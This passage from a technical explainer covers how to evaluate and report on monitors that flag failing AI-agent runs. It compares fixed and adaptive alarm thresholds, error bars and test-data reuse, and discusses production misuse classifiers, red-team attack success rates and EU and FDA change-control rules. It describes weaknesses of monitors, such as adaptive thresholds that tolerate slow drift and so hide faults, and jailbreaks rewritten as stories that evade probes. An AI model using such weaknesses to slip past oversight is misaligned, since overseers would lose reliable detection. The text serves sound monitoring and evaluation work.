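The frozen model is a weak opponent here, though, since the switch changed the robot's model as well as its task. A monitor that reset itself completely at the exact moment of the switch reached 0.613, and one that retrained on all past runs every 20 runs reached 0.625. So most of SFF's lead over the frozen model would also have been available from scheduled retraining, which leaves an advantage of 0.03 for learning after every run. Retraining does need to store old runs, and its updates took up to 13.8 seconds on a small onboard computer. (The researchers planned these two comparisons after they knew the main results.)

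The real-robot runs don't test the alarm threshold. Each stream had only five runs for calibration, and a 10% target needs at least nine successful runs, so the researchers set the target to 50%. They reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

### Why an alarm rate near target is weak evidence

The 21/N bound guaranteed part of SFF's overall result before the test began, because a stream with 300 successes must end up between 3% and 17%, whatever its scores. The observed 8.2% to 8.9% is better than the bound requires, but it is not the independent confirmation that the same figure would be for a fixed threshold.

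Results over short stretches are more informative. Twenty episodes contain too few successes for the bound to rule out any result. The 10% to 12% measured just after a change is therefore evidence of how the monitor behaved, though it doesn't show that the monitor caught any failures.

The monitor that raises an alarm on every tenth run can help identify which measures are informative. If it does as well as the real monitor on some measure in the replay, a good score on that measure is not evidence of skill. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* uses its Trivial Predictor in a similar way to check measures of coverage.

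Two monitors that raise the same number of alarms can also flag different runs. Gui and colleagues count the cases on which an adaptive method and an ideal fixed threshold disagree. When both use the same score, the expected count is the sum, over all cases, of the absolute difference between the target and the adaptive method's chance of an error on that case. For a stable stream of 10,000 runs with evenly spread scores, a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the two would disagree on roughly 380 runs, although both would raise about 1,000 alarms. The company can measure this disagreement in the stable parts of a replay, where the best fixed threshold is easy to find afterwards.

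### Error bars for an adaptive alarm rate

The usual error bar for a rate comes from the binomial formula, which treats each case as a separate coin toss. For a rate α measured over L cases, it gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{L}}.$$

Under the all-runs rule, alarms aren't separate coin tosses. Their surplus over any window is the movement of q divided by η, and on a stable stream q stays in a narrow range. The spread of the surplus therefore hardly grows as the window gets longer, and the spread of the alarm *rate* shrinks in proportion to 1/L. For long windows, Atarmla's formula in *The Price of Self-Calibration* is

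$$\sigma_L \approx \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\eta f}},$$

where f is the density of the scores at the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the square root is about 3.2. The alarm count over 800 cases thus varies by about 3.2 alarms, and so does the count over 3,200. The binomial formula gives 8.5 and 17.

| Cases in the window | Standard deviation from Atarmla's formula | Measured in simulation | Binomial formula |
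|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 | 0.0150 |
| 800 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0106 |
| 1,600 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0075 |
| 3,200 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0053 |

Suppose the company's alarm rate is 12% over 800 runs. By the correct formula, that is 5 standard deviations above the target, so something has changed. The binomial formula would give only 1.9 standard deviations, a difference that could well be due to chance.

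A monitor with worthless scores could also have this narrower error bar, so an alarm rate of 10.0%, give or take 0.4 points, does not show that a monitor is well calibrated.

Binomial error bars are right for a monitor that applies a fixed threshold to independent cases. They are also right for the method in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that recomputes the threshold before every case, because its errors are independent on exchangeable data. The company has to choose the formula that fits the monitor's threshold rule, and Atarmla's formula also assumes independent scores. If similar tasks arrive in clusters, it is safer to replay many stable streams and measure how much the alarm rate varies between them.

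Variation between streams is also the natural basis for error bars on quantities the update rule doesn't control directly, such as detection rate and recovery time. Resampling individual cases and rerunning the monitor on them would destroy their order. The SFF researchers resampled the recorded episodes but kept the scores the monitor had already logged, so their intervals don't include the variation that would come from learning on different episodes. Their interval for the primary test included zero when they resampled episodes (−0.0004 to +0.063) but not when they resampled whole streams (+0.004 to +0.059).

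### Testing a monitor that is recalibrated at intervals

If the company resets its threshold once a month and freezes it in between, it has twelve fixed-threshold monitors a year. Each needs a separate test on runs that weren't used to choose its threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which covers monitors that read an agent's internal activations, proposes rules for deciding the strongest claim that one frozen evaluation supports. It presents these rules as narrower than a safety case or permission to deploy.

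The company can use one batch of labelled runs first to test the current threshold and then to calibrate the next one. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes this approach as *interleaved chunks*, in which each batch of labelled cases is used to test the current model and then to retrain it. For example, the company could test March's threshold on 300 safe runs from late March and then calibrate April's threshold on the same runs. The test is fair because March's threshold was set without those runs. However, the company gets the result when it is about to replace that threshold. To test April's threshold before it goes live, the company needs another set of labelled runs.

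Repeated calibration also raises the chance that at least one threshold will produce too many false alarms. Suppose each month's threshold has a 5% chance of producing a false-alarm rate above the target. If the months are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in twelve months is 46%. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, the chance for each month must be only about 0.4%. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and 300 safe calibration runs, the exact binomial test would then allow 5 alarms instead of 8.

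Even twelve good tests don't show whether a month is the right interval between recalibrations. Suppose an upgrade on the day after a recalibration raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to 11%. The company gets about 1,100 false alarms that month instead of 400, but its average for the year is 4.6%, within its 5% target. Only a replay of the schedule can show how often this happens and how bad it gets. Each threshold in the replay should depend only on labels that would have arrived by the time it was set, and the results should show how the false-alarm rate changes with the threshold's age. If a drift alarm triggers recalibration, the replay should also include the drift detector and its false alarms.

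### Using the same test stream twice

Prequential evaluation tests the monitor on each case before using that case to update it, so every case can legitimately serve both purposes. If the developer looks at the result, changes the step size and replays the same stream, the replay is no longer a legitimate test, because the developer has used the stream to help choose the monitor and it is now a development stream.

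The bias can be large. Suppose a company tests 20 fixed-threshold monitors on 300 safe runs each, and all of them have a true false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.8% on average. If the company picks the monitor with that rate and reports its test result, it will claim to have almost halved its false alarms, even though the monitor scored better than the others only by chance.

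SFF's results may include a case of this. The researchers ran more than 20 monitors on the Spatial tasks with new starting scenes. A variant that retrained the whole network and had an extra forecasting component achieved the highest AUROC, 0.775, compared with 0.752 for SFF. On the suite used to design SFF, the same variant reached only 0.708, compared with 0.750 for SFF. Someone who picked the best monitor after seeing the test results would have chosen that variant and reported 0.775.

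To avoid this, the researchers recorded their settings and main comparisons in time-stamped files, then opened each simulated test suite once. They disclose that they filed the plan for one of the four real-robot comparisons about two hours after opening the result. Three of the five test suites share their tasks with the design suite, so they are weaker evidence that the monitor would work on new tasks.

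Control streams can also reuse calibration data. Leong measured false drift alarms on control streams that all contained the same 500 harmless prompts as one of his calibration streams. Repeating the test with 20 random seeds could not fix this, because the seeds added no new harmless prompts.

The company has only one year of logs, so it can't keep using new test suites. It can tune its update rule on the first nine months, lock everything, and replay the last three months once. If a disappointing result leads the company to change the rule, it can use those three months in the redesign, but it has to wait for new runs to properly test the revised rule.

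## How to report the performance of each kind of monitor

A report on a monitor should show what the developer measured, on which cases, and when the result stops applying. The statements below do this for the invoice company, again using invented counts.

### A statement for a fixed threshold

| Item | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Scoring model 1.3, reading logs from agent version 7, with the threshold frozen at 0.60 on 1 February |
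| Case | One whole agent run, scored after it ends |
| Calibration set | 99 safe runs drawn at random from January's logs, of which 4 scored above 0.60 |
| Guarantee | In expectation, at most 5% of safe runs raise an alarm. For 90% of calibration sets, the true rate is between 2.0% and 9.0% |
| Held-out test | 12 of 300 other safe runs from January raised an alarm: 4.0% (95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%) |
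| Detection | 19 of 20 dangerous runs raised an alarm: 95% (95% interval 76% to 99%) |
| Origin of the dangerous runs | Suppliers' complaints and payment records led the company to all 20, whether or not they had raised an alarm. No attacker knew about the monitor |
| The claim lapses if | The company changes the agent, the scoring model or the threshold, or gives the agent new kinds of task |

The version matters because retraining a scoring model changes its scores, so a score of 0.60 can mean something different in the next release. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a partial remedy for security detectors, which developers retrain constantly to keep up with new threats. The method converts each new model's scores so that a given score corresponds to about the same false-alarm rate in every release. On one held-out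 split, the relative error was at most 2.3% for rates between 10% and 0.1%, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases would flag between 4.9% and 5.1%. The detection rate at that threshold can still change with every release, so the statement must still include the version number.

How the dangerous runs were found can change what the detection rate means. If the company had found its 20 dangerous runs by reviewing the monitor's alarms, the monitor would have scored 100% on them, because the runs it missed would never have entered the test. Finding runs through complaints and payment records avoids this problem but leaves out any dangerous run that nobody noticed.

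A developer who hasn't calibrated a threshold can still report how well a monitor's scores rank cases. Chen and colleagues, for example, report an ROC evaluation on held-out data for their detectors trained on safe data. They state that they did not separately calibrate a threshold, and they present their false-alarm bound as a result about a possible deployment.

### Anthropic's production classifier

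*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores the model's internal state while the model writes. If that score is high enough, a second classifier scores the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The design has no rule for updating the thresholds, so the fixed-threshold statement applies.

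They supply several of its items, including the names of both models, their weights (0.55 and 0.45), the measurement dates, and a definition of the flag rate as the share of queries refused. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores real traffic without affecting users. This is an alarm rate, not a false-alarm rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, though, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%.

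The section on the final system doesn't explain how Anthropic set its thresholds, how many queries the 0.05% covers or how uncertain the figure is. For an earlier version with a single classifier, the researchers set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, that version refused only 0.038% of queries. Users met fewer refusals than planned, but a lower threshold could have kept production refusals within 0.1% and might have caught more attacks.

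Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's report on the original system. The older figure is an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Rates per conversation tend to be higher than rates per query, because a conversation can contain many queries and any of them might be refused. The improvement is smaller when both systems are measured per query. The last-generation system refused 0.073% of production queries, compared with 0.05% for the final system. The two intermediate versions refused fewer than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

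The evidence on detection comes from people who spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. That is a much harder test than CURA's, where the failing agent wasn't trying to evade the monitor. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. The rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four systems. But with a single success, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, even if the attempts were independent. The earlier systems' rates, from 0.009 to 0.019, all fall inside that interval, so the counts alone don't show that the final system is the most robust.

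Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are more explicit about their threshold in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted error on validation data. The error weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss rate. The test sets deliberately differ from the validation data, so the threshold isn't tuned to the kind of prompt it is tested on.

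Kramár and colleagues also report each kind of prompt separately, which is important because the error rates vary widely. Their selected probe has a weighted test error of 2.64%. It flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It misses 2.4% of attacks that use existing jailbreaks, but 42.5% of attacks that a language model rewrote as stories. They write that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini, but they don't identify the tested probe as a deployed one, so these rates may not match the performance of Google's live monitor.

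### A statement for an adaptive threshold

Suppose the company uses the all-runs rule in March, when an upgrade raises the scores of safe runs by 0.1. The company has also replayed recorded streams to measure detection.

| Item | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.72, the score that 10% of February's runs exceeded |
| Update rule | After every run, the threshold rises by 0.045 if there was an alarm and falls by 0.005 if there wasn't (10% target, step size 0.05, scores between 0 and 1) |
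| Labels and delay | No labels. Each run's alarm decision moves the threshold immediately |
| Bound after 10,000 updates | The alarm rate must be between 9.79% and 10.21% |
| Observed alarm rate | 1,002 alarms in 10,000 runs (10.02%) |
| Worst window | 25 alarms in 200 consecutive runs (12.5%). The rule allows up to 41 |
| Detection with no change | 70% (95% interval 61% to 78%) |
| Detection after the upgrade | 45% (36% to 55%) |
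| Detection during a wave of forged emails | 33% (31% to 35%) |
| Detection once a slow decline has made every run careless | 10% (9% to 11%) |
| Path of the threshold | From 0.72 to 0.82, with a low of 0.59 and a high of 0.92. The full record is attached |
| Drift tolerated | Scores can rise by 0.001 per run without lifting the average alarm rate above 12% |

The invented intervals around the detection rates represent variation between replayed streams. The four detection rates are the most informative figures because the update rule doesn't control them. The alarm rate in the same month would have been close to 10% under any of the four conditions.

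Evaluators can also check the alarm count against the change in the threshold. A rise from 0.72 to 0.82 means there were 0.10/0.05 = 2 more alarms than the 1,000 the target allows, or 1,002 in total. If the log has a different number, someone has changed the threshold by hand or the program has a bug.

At the last row's rate of 0.001 per run, scores would cross the entire scale from 0 to 1 in 1,000 runs, or three days. The company's monitor therefore tolerates practically any slow rise. If growing carelessness raised every score by 0.2 over a month, the monitor would give only four extra alarms. *The Price of Self-Calibration* recommends that certification of adaptive monitors cover the drift they tolerate, the faults this tolerance can hide, and how the developer calibrated any other detector that uses the alarms as input. A developer can calculate all of this from the design settings before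 deployment.

If the company instead used the safe-only rule and its reviewers took three days to label each run, the bound would apply to the false-alarm rate, but labels would arrive about 1,000 runs late. After a month's 9,980 safe runs, that rate could differ from the 10% target by as much as 1,020/9,980, or 10.2 percentage points. The company could therefore guarantee only that the month's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 20.2%.

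*Streaming Failure Forecasting* states such a guarantee briefly and well. It gives a bound of about two percentage points after 1,000 successful episodes, and notes that the bound is cumulative and doesn't hold for each condition separately.

### When to leave a rate out

The same researchers were right to report no false-alarm rate for real robots, where each stream had only five calibration runs. Even if all five were successful and the threshold were set at their highest score, a new successful run would have a 1 in 6 (17%) chance of scoring higher, so five runs can't support a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate. With nine successful runs, the chance falls to 1 in 10. The researchers limited their real-robot claims to how well the scores ranked failures.

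Reporting a false-alarm rate from those runs would have shown nothing about a monitor with a 10% target. The monitor had a 50% target on those runs, and its update rule would have pulled the rate towards 50% over a long enough stream. Quoting the 8% to 9% from the simulations would have been worse, because readers might have assumed that it also held on real robots.

The invoice company should do the same for rare kinds of run. If it has only 13 safe runs involving a certain type of supplier dispute, it can put a dash in the results table and explain that setting a 5% threshold requires at least 19 safe runs of that type. This is more useful than reporting a rate based on 13 runs.

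### Five overstated sentences

A company reports that "our adaptive monitor has a false-alarm rate of 8%," but it measured this rate with the threshold frozen at 0.68, and the threshold has since moved. It should write: "With the threshold held at 0.68, 24 of 300 safe runs raised an alarm (8.0%, 95% interval 5.4% to 11.6%). The threshold is now 0.82, and we have not tested it there." If the company kept the scores from those 300 runs, it can count how many exceed 0.82, but that count will apply to the agent as it was before it was upgraded.

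A report can state a long-run alarm rate as "Over the last 10,000 runs, 10.02% raised an alarm. We have no guarantee for any single run." Writing "Each run has a 10% chance of raising an alarm" would treat that rate as a probability for the next run, which the data don't support.

A report that calls a monitor "certified" has to name the property that the certificate covers. For CURA's 10% threshold, it could read: "With 95% confidence over possible calibration sets, this threshold raises an alarm on at most 10% of successful runs by this agent. The certificate does not cover detection."

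Kumar and colleagues distinguish certified thresholds from "empirical" ones, which they tuned on the recorded runs to reach a chosen false-alarm rate. The monitor caught 49.3% of failures with the empirical threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 42.3% with the certified 10% threshold. Their estimate that stopping runs at the first alarm would save 28.3% of output tokens also uses an empirical threshold, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A report that uses both kinds of threshold should label each result as certified or empirical.

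An adaptive monitor's update rule that keeps the alarm rate at 10% does so whatever the agent does, so a company can't use that rate as evidence that the agent is behaving safely. *The Price of Self-Calibration* compares this mistake to treating a balanced ledger as proof that nobody stole anything. The company could instead write: "The alarm rate has stayed at 10%, as the update rule requires. We audited 60 random runs that scored between the old threshold and the current one, and found none dangerous."

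Even a measured false-alarm rate near its target leaves detection open. On one test suite in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the learning monitor and the frozen scoring model had similar false-alarm rates in the first 20 episodes after a change, at 11.7% and 10.8%. The learning monitor flagged 90% of the failed episodes, and the frozen model flagged 44%. (Both figures include alarms that came late in an episode.)

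Suppose a company reports a false-alarm rate of 4% at a threshold of 0.60, based on 300 test runs. The usual confidence interval, which ends at 6.9%, applies if the company chose the threshold beforehand, but not if it tried many thresholds on those runs and kept the one it liked best. Chen and colleagues use a bound that holds for every threshold at once. It has the same formula as the 95% confidence band for a drift test's reference scores, and for 300 runs it adds 7.8 percentage points to the measured rate.

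The corrected version is: "We chose the threshold on these 300 runs. At that threshold, 4.0% of the runs raised an alarm, and the true alarm rate is below 12% with 95% confidence." Testing the threshold on new runs would usually allow a tighter bound.

Both laboratories disclose that they used test data to make some of their choices. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for pairs of classifiers by minimizing the number of successful attacks in the test set. Kramár and colleagues swept the thresholds of their two-stage systems and plotted the results on test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter. Varying one parameter is less likely to produce a good result by chance than choosing among many different monitors, but the best point on the curve is still likely to look slightly better than it would on new data.

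### Changes that a developer describes in advance

Regulators who approve AI systems before sale face a similar problem, since a system may change after they approve it. The EU and the US both let developers describe certain changes in advance instead of seeking a new approval for each one. The invoice company's agent probably falls under neither set of rules, but the rules are a useful guide to what a developer should document about an adaptive monitor.

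Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A change to such a system or its performance isn't substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and requires the conformity assessment to have covered the changes. A new operating system or software architecture can require a new assessment if it may affect compliance.

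The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that use AI. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on describing future changes in an application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission.

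Article 43(4) is part of a law, while the FDA presents its guidance as recommendations. Both cover what will change and how that will affect performance, but an FDA plan also covers how the manufacturer will test each modification before using it.

The company's update rule changes the threshold 10,000 times a month, so testing each modification separately isn't practical. The company would have to treat the rule itself as the planned modification, validate it by replay, and state the range within which the threshold may move. Most of the information needed for this plan is already in the adaptive statement. A different step size or a retrained scoring model would fall outside the plan and need its own test.

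A threshold that someone resets every month fits the EU exception less clearly, because the recital refers to automatic adaptation. Vecchione's summary of the FDA plan contains no restriction to automatic adaptation.

Sandoval and Topcu's maintenance procedure for classifier probes is an example of what a change plan for a monitor could look like. It sets limits in advance on how far recall may fall and over-blocking may rise, and tests each update on labelled cases not used to fit it. If no update passes within a fixed labelling budget, the automated process stops, and the operator has to fine-tune the classifier itself.

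An impact assessment should cover a whole series of changes. In the procedure's longest simulated sequence, every repair passed its own check, but together the repairs left the drift monitor classifying attacks as normal traffic. A plan for such a monitor should therefore limit both how much each update may change performance and how far the reference traffic may move from the original.
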